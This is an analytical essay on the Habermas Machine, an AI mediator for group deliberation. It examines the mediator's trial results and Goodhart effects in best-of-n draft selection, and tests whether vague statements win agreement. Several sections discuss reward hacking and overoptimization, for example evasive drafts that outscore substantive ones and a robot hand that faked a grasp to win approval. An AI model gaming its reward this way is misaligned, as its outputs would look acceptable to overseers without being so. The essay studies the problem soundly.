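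*Habermas Machine* goes through one session from the study's supplement, in which five participants discussed compulsory voting. The four statements they voted on came from the four versions of the system, and the full machine's statement won the first vote. It acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but came down mainly against it. It also recommended that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an idea no participant had suggested. After the critiques, the revised statements changed only minor details, and the winner of the second vote came from the fine-tuned model without a simulated election. Four of the five participants ended up opposed to fines for people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part by the critique stage.

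The new proposal in this session could help the group, since a good mediator often finds an option that neither side thought of. But few people would object to it in a fifteen-minute exercise, because it doesn't say what the encouragement would be or who would pay for it. A single session can't show whether the machine's new proposals are more typically helpful or too vague to object to.

The critiques seem to have made a difference in general, even if they didn't do much in this case. Revised statements got more approval than the first ones, and according to Tessler and colleagues, the extra approval remained after they controlled for participants' time and effort. People may value a statement more after working on it, so the developers ran a test that left critiques out of the revision, to separate the content of the critiques from the effort of writing them. The result is some of the better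 evidence that the machine responds to what people tell it.

### Against human mediators

The main comparison was with human mediators, who read the same kind of private opinions and wrote their own group statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of choices, a modest advantage over the 50% that would indicate no preference.

The human mediators came from the same pool as the participants, and *Habermas Machine* calls them untrained, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. They also couldn't do most of what a professional does, such as asking a participant what she meant or noticing that two people had misunderstood each other. The trial compared the machine with people as writers of short texts, which is the part of mediation that suits a language model best.

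The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 125.9 words, compared with 105 for the human ones. Longer statements can cover more people's points, and readers may take length as a sign of care. Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary of the study from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, adds that participants found the machine better at presenting the majority position, while the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how they included the minority position.

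The gap in speed was much wider, with the machine taking seconds and the human mediators several minutes. The developers think the system's main promise is that it makes deliberation quick, fair and scalable, and they put less weight on the idea of "superhuman" mediation. That emphasis seems right, because a tool that writes about as well as a conscientious volunteer, at almost no cost, would be useful even if the figure were 50%.

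### Did people change their minds?

The group agreement index rose by about eight points after the machine mediated. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In a group of five in which everybody takes a side, each person who moves from the minority to the majority raises the index by 40 points, from 20 to 60 or from 60 to 100. An average rise of eight points corresponds to a net of only one such move for every five groups, or one participant in 25. If all the newly unanimous groups had started at four to one, they alone would have raised the cohort's average by more than six points. Much of the convergence may thus consist of lone dissenters joining the other four, but the index doesn't show why they changed sides.

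The developers also ran a control in which participants saw one another's opinions but had no mediator. Agreement did not rise in these groups. This rules out some simple explanations, for example that people drift together whenever they answer the same question twice, or that reading other views is enough. It doesn't show which part of mediation did the work. Participants in the mediated groups also read a statement that spoke for the whole group, criticised it, and voted on it, and a text that begins with "we" may put some pressure on a person who isn't sure she belongs to that "we". (Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, as mentioned earlier.)

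Human mediators raised group agreement on the underlying question by about as much as the machine did, even though participants liked the machine's statements better. In this study, stronger endorsement of a statement did not lead to more agreement about the issue. This is mildly reassuring about the worry that AI can manipulate a group into consensus, since ordinary people writing statements had a similar effect.

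The developers then repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited with the Sortition Foundation, which promotes the selection of citizens by lot. This sample matched the UK population, unlike the participants whose ratings trained the machine, who came from a crowd-working site where people over 65 were underrepresented. The machine performed about as well as before, and groups again became less divided.

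On some topics, the views of separate groups in the assembly shifted in the same direction, although the groups had no contact with each other. One explanation is that the better arguments persuaded people in every group. But all the groups also had the same mediator, and a language model with a slight political lean could have pushed them all the same way. The developers tested for this and found no relationship between bias in the machine's statements and the changes in participants' views. This is evidence against the second explanation, but its strength depends on how well their measure of bias, which they derived from numerical representations of the texts, detects a slight lean.

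All of these changes occurred within a session, and the study did not follow participants up later.

### Unchanged views and a new favourite statement

Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds, but in 66.6% they chose the group statement, which a machine had written for five people, as the best expression of their view. These percentages add up to 126.9, so if they cover the same rounds, participants both reported no change and chose the group statement in at least 26.9% of them.

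This is not contradictory. She may have found that the statement put her view better than she had. People don't always express their opinions well in a paragraph typed for a study. Bakker and colleagues had already found that their system's statements got more top ratings for quality, and they warned that participants might partly be using quality as a stand-in for agreement. She might also have recognised her own view in the statement, along with additions she had no reason to object to. Or the statement might have been general enough to fit her view and the opposite one equally well. She may also have shifted a little and not noticed, or not wanted to say so.

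The two percentages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for whether she could accept a policy based on the statement. But the 66.6% can't be the share of people whom the process persuaded, because most participants said their views hadn't changed. Much of the endorsement must therefore come from statements that accommodated the views people already had.

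Participants did report a change in the other 39.7% of rounds, and the rise in the group agreement index shows that some of them changed sides. If the estimate of one in 25 is roughly right, the net shift between sides was very small. Most of the reported changes were therefore probably in how strongly people held a view or in the conditions they attached to it, or else they cancelled each other out. A woman who still opposes compulsory voting but now thinks the government should do more about turnout has learned something from the exercise, but the index would not record it.

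## How can optimizing an agreement score pull it away from acceptability?

The ablation showed that much of the Habermas Machine's success comes from searching many drafts for the one people will probably rank highest. Whether that draft is also the most acceptable depends on why some drafts score higher than others.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break the proxy's link to the goal. Each can happen when a system writes group statements, and several can happen at once.

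| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in statement-writing |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses the errors that raise scores | The winning draft is partly more acceptable and partly just better written |
| Extremal | Very high scores come from unusual cases, where the usual relationship fails | The top drafts score well because they commit nobody to anything |
| Causal | Somebody changes a thing that used to accompany the goal, and the goal stays where it was | Designers make statements longer because people liked the long ones |
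| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the proxy | A participant exaggerates her opinion to move the result |

### Picking the best of 32 drafts

The regressional variant is the simplest to calculate. Suppose each draft's score is the sum of its acceptability and its surface appeal, meaning everything else that makes people rate it well, such as fluent prose or a friendly tone. The two vary independently across drafts, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The system writes 32 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

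1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore about 2.07 × 1.41 ≈ 2.93.
3. Acceptability and surface appeal vary equally, so on average each supplies half of this. The winner's acceptability is about 1.46, and so is its surface appeal.

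If the system could measure acceptability directly, it would pick the most acceptable draft, which would be 2.07 standard deviations above average. Choosing by score achieves about 71% of that gain. The chosen draft is 1.46 standard deviations above average, which still makes it more acceptable than about 93% of drafts, but half of its score is unrelated to acceptability.

The third step uses a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for a proxy with independent, normally distributed noise. With both averages at zero, it becomes

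expected acceptability = score × Var(acceptability) / [Var(acceptability) + Var(surface appeal)].

Under this formula a higher score always means higher expected acceptability, so the regressional variant can't by itself make the search harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because one can use Bayes' theorem to discount the score by the right fraction. That fraction is a half in the example, but finding it for a real system would require some measure of acceptability besides the ratings. Discounting every draft's score by the same fraction also corrects only the estimate of the winning draft's acceptability, without changing which draft wins.

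The result is quite sensitive to the assumption of equal variances. All the drafts come from one model that has read the same five opinions, so they may differ little in acceptability but a lot in wording. If surface appeal has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the gain in acceptability drops from 1.46 to about 0.93. With the original variances, doubling the number of drafts from 32 to 64 raises the gain only from 1.46 to about 1.66.

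### When the top-scoring drafts are the worst

In the extremal variant, a search can do worse than picking a draft at random. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In the first, the learned relationship is a simplification that is accurate only in the familiar range. A reward model might learn from ordinary drafts that people like moderate wording, and then give higher and higher scores to emptier and emptier wording. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above its design range.

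People's own ratings might also have such a boundary. Toning down a statement on speed limits first makes it more acceptable by removing claims that some residents reject, but eventually it removes the commitments too. "Drivers should take care near schools" may please both the residents who want a 20 mph limit and those who want no new limit, until the council treats it as a mandate for 20 mph. However, Dong and colleagues did not find that people rated vague statements higher in two large discussions.

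Suppose, though, that one draft in twenty is evasive in this way, and that these drafts outscore every ordinary draft but have an acceptability one standard deviation below average. The ordinary drafts behave as in the previous example.

| Number of drafts | Average acceptability of the winner if no drafts are evasive | Chance that at least one draft is evasive | Average acceptability of the winner if 5% of drafts are evasive |
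|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 19% | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 56% | −0.01 |
| 32 | 1.46 | 81% | −0.52 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 96% | −0.90 |

Searching through four or five drafts gives the best result. Searching through 16 is about as good as picking a draft at random, and searching through 32 is clearly worse. Among ordinary drafts, a higher score still goes with higher acceptability. But evasive drafts get the highest scores, and a thorough search nearly always selects one of them.

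El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can cause a similar reversal even without a special class of bad items. Errors are heavy-tailed when huge ones are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Among the top items, the correlation between proxy and goal can then become negative, whereas with normally distributed errors it fades extremely slowly.

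Suppose an item's score is its true value, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error. To score at least 4, a worthless item needs an error of at least 4, while a perfect one needs an error of at least 3. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed distributions, an error known to exceed *x* averages *x* + *x*/1.5. Among items that score at least 4, the worthless ones therefore average about 6.7 and the perfect ones only 6, so a higher score tends to indicate a worse item.

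In this case, where errors are independent of true value, stricter selection first raises the expected value of the chosen item, then lowers it back to that of an item picked at random. More generally, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the errors may depend on the goal, and gives an example in which maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal. The evasive drafts are a simple case of this dependence, which is why the winner can be worse than average.

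Heavy-tailed errors are probably less of a problem for agreement scores than for many other proxies. A rating from 1 to 7 can be off by at most 6 points. The Habermas Machine's predicted scores are unbounded, but the machine converts them into rankings, so an extremely high prediction can only put a draft first in one person's ranking. Neither the bounded scale nor the rankings protect against evasive drafts, which can win just by being everyone's first choice.

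### Changing the causes and gaming the score

Choosing among existing drafts can produce the first two variants, but the causal variant requires somebody to intervene. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

Something similar could happen with mentions of participants' opinions. A human mediator who has understood all five residents will tend to mention each of their concerns, so this is a sign of a good statement. If the designers reward their system for mentioning everyone, it will learn to include a phrase for each resident whether or not the proposal takes that resident's concerns into account. Residents may still respond warmly to seeing their point in the text.

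Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct case is metric manipulation, where somebody changes the measurement itself. For example, an organiser who removed "neutral" from the rating scale would probably increase the share of participants who agree, without changing the statement.

In the adversarial variant, other people know the proxy and have their own aims. A participant might overstate how much she dislikes a draft so that the system gives her more weight. Tessler and colleagues mention this as a weakness of welfare functions, which use the strength of each person's preference. A campaign group could also study which phrasings win and word its demands to match.

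Incentives can have the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "cobra effect", after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A council that paid consultants according to how much agreement they reached might end up with consultations on questions that hardly divided anyone.

### Experiments on reward models

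The most thorough experiments on this problem come from research on training chatbots, where developers use reward models to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. If developers keep optimizing responses to score higher on a reward model, the responses eventually get worse. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

Measuring the effect with people would have required a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from most of these labels. The researchers then generated *n* responses to a prompt, kept the one that a proxy scored highest, and looked up its gold score. This method, best-of-*n*, is essentially what an AI mediator does with its drafts. As *n* increased, the gold score first rose and then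 fell. The following formula fitted the results well:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the gain in gold score over an unselected response. The distance *d* measures how far selection moves the output from what the model would usually write, and for best-of-*n* it depends only on *n*. α is the initial rate of gain, and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. R is highest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal variant, because regressional errors alone would have let the gold score keep rising.

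The distance grows slowly with the number of drafts, from about 1.35 for 16 drafts to 1.58 for 32, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully at 60,000. They found that larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

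The rise and fall now looks less universal than it did in 2022. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-*n* the expected true score has at most one turning point, so it can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" even though it allows for steady improvement, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods.

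Khalaf and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the evasive drafts example. They generated 60,000 responses and made the proxy disagree with the true score only among the top-scoring ones. Even when this affected just the top 5%, a softer rule, which favours high scores but sometimes picks a lower one, did better than always taking the highest score. Its true reward was about 10% higher once there were about 50 responses to choose from. The researchers built in the disagreement, so the experiment shows what effect a small faulty region can have, but not how often real reward models have one.

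Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how much search a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, d²),

where *M* is the number of comparisons from which the proxy learned. Once d² passes log M, searching harder adds nothing. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. Such growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among normally distributed draws with noisy information, which is the best-of-32 calculation in a more general form.

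By this standard, the Habermas Machine's search is light. If each of the 2,110 people involved in its training ranked four statements just once, they made over 12,000 comparisons. The logarithm of that number is about 9.4, while d² for the best of 32 drafts is only about 2.5. The law leaves out constants that could change this result, but it gives no reason to think the machine searches far harder than its data can support.

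Other recent work proposes better ways to search. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that best-of-*n* gets worse past a critical number of responses, and design an alternative that doesn't. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For mediation, Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that the system could ask a participant clarifying questions when its prediction of her preferences is uncertain.

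Better reward models are not a complete solution. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward models that reason before scoring do better in validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once somebody optimizes against them. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't help much either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in these methods, and correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove it.

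In these experiments the "truth" is usually the output of a larger model or the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens when a model predicts judgements imperfectly, but much weaker evidence about whether the judgements themselves are a good guide.

### From a predicted rating to acceptability

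Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and people's labels from the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because the people giving it feedback approved of what they saw.

For group statements it helps to split the second mismatch in two. If all the quantities are on the same scale, then

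predicted rating − acceptability = (predicted rating − actual rating) + (actual rating − the person's view) + (the person's view − acceptability).

The first error is in the reward model's prediction, which might be a 6 for a resident who would give a 4. The second occurs when a rating doesn't reflect the resident's actual view. She may give a 6 because the statement is well written, or because she wants to finish the session. The third occurs when she sincerely supports the statement but wouldn't if she knew that enforcement near schools would take police officers away from her own street.

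A vote after the drafts are written corrects the first error by replacing the predicted ratings with real ones, but the other two errors remain because they affect the vote itself. For example, suppose that acceptability and the three errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that the system again picks the draft with the highest predicted rating out of 32. The predicted rating now has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

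| Quantity | Average for the winning draft |
|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 4.1 |
| Actual rating | 3.1 |
| The participants' view | 2.1 |
| Acceptability | 1.0 |

When real participants rate the winner, the developers will notice that it gets 3.1 instead of 4.1, and they can improve the reward model. But 3.1 still looks excellent, and the developers couldn't tell from the ratings that the participants' view of the statement is only 2.1 or that its acceptability is 1.0. A perfect reward model would remove the first error, but the system could then select more strongly for the other two errors as well as for acceptability.

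The vote also corrects the first error only among the drafts that participants see. The simulated election eliminates the rest, so participants can't choose a good draft that the reward model scored too low. And when they pick their favourite of the remaining statements, they again select for anything that raises a statement's appeal more than its acceptability.

Repeated rounds may add to the second error, because a system can influence the answers it collects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users state preferences that drift towards what they have already consumed. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated this drift. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 random settings, which would normally make measured satisfaction a good proxy. But the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true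 satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. But a mediator also has some influence on the views it measures when it shows people a group statement, asks for critiques and then asks for new ratings.

### How much difference does it make in practice?

This mathematics shows that the Habermas Machine's statements could be less acceptable than their ratings suggest, not that they are. The size of any gap depends on facts about real drafts, such as how often they are evasive. If one draft in 200 is evasive instead of one in 20, the highest-scoring of 32 drafts has an average acceptability of about 1.10 instead of −0.52. The system would be the same in both cases, and the ratings might be too.

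There are reasons to expect little harm in small groups. Choosing from 16 or 32 drafts is light selection compared with choosing from thousands of responses, as in the experiments on reward models. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* can be as good as any method if *n* is well chosen and the model is already likely enough to write good responses. Five participants can also check the winning statement against their own opinions, and at least some will notice if it is empty or misrepresents them.

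This check gets weaker with larger groups. Tessler and colleagues point out that it is already hard to evaluate a statement that combines 1,000 opinions, for example to tell whether the model made some of them up. They write that as checking becomes less reliable, the risk of rewarding output that only appears good increases.

There is also more selection than the number of drafts suggests. Participants vote on the four remaining drafts, the system revises the winner and searches again, and developers who compare versions by endorsement will keep the one that scores best. Each step selects for the same ratings, and so for the same errors in them. One could estimate the combined effect by varying the number of drafts from 4 to 64, telling participants what each winning statement would mean in practice, and checking whether their informed acceptance rises with the number of drafts as fast as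 their first ratings do.

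## Do vaguer statements win more agreement?

In the earlier example, searching through 32 drafts went wrong because one draft in twenty was evasive, and evasive drafts outscored all the others. That example rests on the assumption that evasiveness scores well, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether candidates gain votes by not saying what they would do.

### Why vagueness might pay

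In 1972 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle treated a vague candidate as a lottery over policies, whose appeal depends on how voters feel about risk. Suppose a resident wants a speed limit of 20 mph. One statement promises 25, and another would let the council set either 20 or 30, with equal chances. On average, both leave the limit 5 mph away from what she wants. If each extra mile per hour bothers her more than the last, she prefers the definite 25. But if she cares mostly about getting exactly 20, and 25 is almost as bad to her as 30, she prefers the gamble. On this theory, vague statements appeal most to people who find a compromise almost as bad as losing outright.

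Benjamin Page offered a different explanation in 1976. He argued that voters have limited attention and that a candidate who uses it on a divisive issue will annoy somebody, so candidates talk about peace and prosperity instead. A group statement also has limited room, so a sentence on educating drivers takes the place of one on the limit itself.

Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, described strategic ambiguity in 1984. A company's leaders may deliberately choose a broad phrase so that departments with different aims can each read their own aim into it and still feel that they share a mission. Similarly, a resident who wants a 20 mph limit may read "safer speeds near schools" as a promise of 20, while her neighbour reads it as better enforcement of 30. Both rate it 6, and neither is knowingly taking a risk, because neither has noticed that the phrase can be read another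 way.

Experiments on political candidates give this idea some support. Tomz and van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, varied how precisely candidates stated their positions and found that imprecision did not repel voters on average and may even have attracted them. But Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 US election and found that ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination. Among some respondents, it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. Krupnikov and Ryan (2017), in *Choice vs. Action*, object that earlier research treats choosing a candidate as equivalent to acting on that choice. Their experiment separates stating a preference from voting when participants must give something up to vote. An endorsement rating is much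 closer to stating a preference, since participants give up nothing to provide one.

It is unclear how far this applies to group statements. Voters compare a vague candidate with a rival and know which party each belongs to. They also know that the candidate, if elected, will settle the vague points. A group statement often comes with no one who will settle its vague points.

### How a bland statement could win

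Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that optimizing for endorsement in groups far larger than five might produce short, bland statements. They don't explain how this would happen, but the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs, could select such a statement. Suppose a town has three camps of equal size, each with its own detailed plan for speed limits, and a fourth statement says only that roads should be safe for everyone. Each camp ranks its own plan first, the bland statement second and the other camps' plans below it. The bland statement then beats every plan by two to one and wins, although it is nobody's first choice.

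The number of camps causes this, and the number of people matters only because larger groups tend to contain more camps. A town of a thousand people split 60 to 40 between two detailed plans would still choose the larger camp's plan. A group of five may well have a majority for something specific, which could be one reason the statements in the original trials were informative.

Designers can try to prevent blandness directly. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes PROSE, a system in which a language model writes statements for groups of people whose views it has read. The prompt specifies a "short, strong opinion" with a single clear stance and a "VERY HIGH" level of detail. It also prohibits listing multiple viewpoints, which rules out statements of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y". The system enforces a minimum length, 10 for one dataset and 8 for another, to make sure statements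 are meaningful.

A minimum length can't do much by itself to prevent vagueness. One of the university policies that Dong and colleagues wrote for their research on ambiguity is 19 words long and commits the university to a "diverse, inclusive, and welcoming learning environment" for everyone in its community, but it is hard to say what the policy forbids.

### Measuring ambiguity by its consequences

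A text can sound precise and still cause disputes over its meaning, so asking readers how vague it sounds is not a reliable test. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that all new commercial developments must achieve net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion. It is unclear whether a developer could comply by buying carbon offsets abroad, or whether a net-zero building would comply if its tenants weren't net-zero. By contrast, people may hate a rule that raises the retirement age from 66 to 68 for everyone in 2028, but they will agree about what it means.

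Their measure, DELTA, therefore captures consequential ambiguity, which is how much readers disagree about what a text permits or forbids in concrete cases.

1. Each rater reads a policy and a case, and answers two questions: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it?
2. The two answers become one judgement, *x*. It is 1 if the rater thinks the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, and 0 if the rater thinks the reverse. If the rater gives the same answer to both questions, for example because the policy doesn't address the case, *x* is 0.5.
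3. The disagreement on that case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average judgement of all the raters.
4. The policy's DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

If x̄ is the chance that a randomly drawn verdict is "permitted", then 2x̄(1 − x̄) is the chance that two independent verdicts conflict. This chance is at most one half, so the formula doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1.

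Disagreement can arise in two ways, and the score splits exactly into a part for each:

4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

Here ℓ is the number of raters, xₖ is the judgement of rater *k*, and s² is the variance of the judgements. The first part, intra-rater indeterminacy, comes from individual raters who can't tell what the policy implies. The second, inter-rater disagreement, comes from raters who differ from one another. With ten raters, some possible results are:

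| Judgements of ten raters | Average | Intra-rater part | Inter-rater part | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 permitted, 5 prohibited | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 permitted, 1 prohibited | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 permitted | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 undecided | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 permitted, 4 undecided, 2 prohibited | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

A policy with three cases that came out like the first three rows would score about 0.45. This score depends on the choice of cases and raters, so it means little on its own. Dong and colleagues say that two policies' scores are comparable only if the same raters judged both policies on the same cases.

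DELTA doesn't directly measure emptiness, so an empty statement can score anywhere on the scale, depending on how raters interpret what it leaves out. One of the university policies reads, in full, "The university affirms its commitment to truth." If every rater decides that it permits any speech and prohibits none, its score is 0, the same as for a perfectly clear rule. If every rater answers "no" to both questions, its score is 1.

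### How well simulated raters do

Judging every statement against dozens of cases takes too much human work, so Dong and colleagues used language models. GPT-5 took two policies at a time and wrote cases that comply with the first but violate the second. It also invented 30 raters in pairs with opposing interests, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the questions as each rater would. With 60 cases, each statement requires 3,600 yes-or-no answers. They chose the smaller model because models that reason at length tend to give more uniform answers, and the measure depends on variation in the answers.

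To check the simulation, they recruited US adults, balanced between Republicans, Independents and Democrats, to apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people for each policy. The policy rankings from simulated and human scores had a moderate correlation of 0.48, though this rests on one topic and 20 policies. The alternatives did worse. A measure of how concrete a policy's words are had little relationship with human disagreement, and asking a language model to rate ambiguity directly did only slightly better.

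Dong and colleagues also built a test, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, to separate how vague a policy sounds from how differently people would apply it. Ten policies used loose language but could be expected to be applied the same way by different raters. Ten others used administrative language built around contested terms. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings by language models put the policies in nearly the reverse order. They designed the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they don't claim that DELTA would do well on a test designed to expose its own weaknesses.

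The simulated raters can also be quite unlike the people concerned. The prompts for rating British participants' statements on prison numbers didn't mention the UK, and one of the raters was a 67-year-old homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan. The theft of her car had made her want savings from decarceration to appear on her property tax bill.

### What happened to support

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree by postponing their disagreement until particular cases arose. They first looked at four Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan in 2015 and three from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate, about consumption, housing and energy. Polis had sorted the voters in each conversation into two opinion groups. A statement's bridging score was its approval rate in whichever group liked it less, so a statement with 80% approval in one group and 30%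 in the other scored 0.30.

More ambiguous statements did not reliably get higher bridging scores in any of the four conversations. The correlation stayed close to zero for Uber and consumption. It was negative for energy, between −0.14 and −0.30 depending on the rule for excluding statements with few votes, but Dong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. They think an ambiguous proposal may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

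They then scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly. To see whether ambiguity could bridge a real disagreement, they kept only the 203 rounds (1,706 ratings) in which at least one participant was initially in favour and at least one against. More ambiguous statements got clearly fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of participants who disagreed changed only modestly. The ambiguous statements apparently drew less enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

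This makes a search for high ratings less likely to favour ambiguous statements, since a statement that turns 7s into 5s has a lower average rating. But an organiser who reported only the share of participants who didn't disagree would see almost no difference between a clear statement and an ambiguous one.

### How much the null result covers

The simulated scores' correlation of 0.48 with human judgements limits what the Polis analysis could detect. If the scores are about as accurate for these conversations as for university policies, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.4 between ambiguity and bridging would show up as only about 0.19. The analysis of the Uber conversation used 63 statements, which gives a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so that conversation alone couldn't rule out a fairly strong effect. Four conversations with results around or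 below zero make a strong effect unlikely, but a weak one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The people on Polis also wrote their own statements, and no system searched through drafts for the one with the highest expected approval. Such a search could find an unusual draft that combines high approval with very little content, even if ambiguity and approval are unrelated on average. Without such a search, the Polis conversations provide little evidence about this extremal variant of the Goodhart effect.

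The Habermas Machine's statements did come from a search, but Dong and colleagues scored only the winners, which could hide an advantage of ambiguity. If a draft can win either by being a good compromise or by being vague enough to offend nobody, all the winners will have decent ratings, but the vague ones will tend to be weaker compromises because they needed less substance to win. Among the winners, ambiguity may then have no relationship with ratings, or a negative one, even though it helped some of them win. The right test would compare winners with losers from the same round. Researchers could start with the public data, whose 2,693 statements include the losing candidates with their ratings. But even the losers that participants saw had mostly passed a simulated election first, so a full test would also need the drafts that the machine discarded.

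Disagreement within a group could also explain both the ambiguity and the lukewarm ratings. A group that starts out split three to two may get a more hedged statement than one split four to one, and may like any statement less. Dong and colleagues describe their analysis of bridging as observational and say that it can't establish causes. They also didn't account for statement length.

I think the most important limitation is the use of the total DELTA score, because its two parts should have opposite effects on support.

 

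Strategic ambiguity in Eisenberg's sense requires readers who are each confident of a different meaning. This raises only inter-rater ambiguity, and these readers should be enthusiastic. Readers who can't tell what a statement implies raise intra-rater ambiguity, and they have reason to be lukewarm. If both kinds are common, their effects on support could cancel out when ambiguity is measured as a single total. Correlating support with each kind separately would test this.

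### People who wrote for a score

*Agora* is the closest experiment on writing to maximize support, though its writers were human. Forty-four university students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a draft, and the students could revise as often as they liked. The students whose proposals got the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

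The researchers scored the drafts with a rubric that ignores popularity:

| Dimension | Range | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (*V*) | 0–1 | Nonsense or an attempt to trick the model | A policy statement made in good faith |
| Specificity (*S*) | 0–3 | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" | Several concrete parameters, such as an amount and who pays for it |
| Justification (*J*) | 0–2 | No reason | A complete link from a reason to the proposal |
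| Perspective acknowledgment (*P*) | 0–1 | One-sided | Makes room for a competing concern |

A statement's quality score is *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*)/3. "Minimum wage should be raised" gives a direction but no amount, so it gets 1 for specificity (*S*) and a quality score of about 0.11. "Raise the minimum wage to $15 because workers cannot afford basic necessities" gets 2 for specificity and 2 for justification (*J*), for a quality score of about 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the statements after closely matching the scores of two human coders on 12 pilot statements.

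Predicted support rose from near 50% to roughly 70–75%, whether or not students could hear the interviewees. The statements from students who couldn't hear them seemed worse, with an average quality of 0.35 compared with 0.46, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. One of these students described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning of the statement". Another participant, who could hear the interviewees, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

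These remarks show that people who write for an agreement score will try vagueness, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Specificity was nearly the same in both conditions (1.68 and 1.57 out of 3), and most of the difference in quality came from acknowledging other perspectives. The support levels were also GPT-4.1's predictions. If it overestimates how much people like vague proposals, the students learned to raise predicted support, not necessarily actual support.

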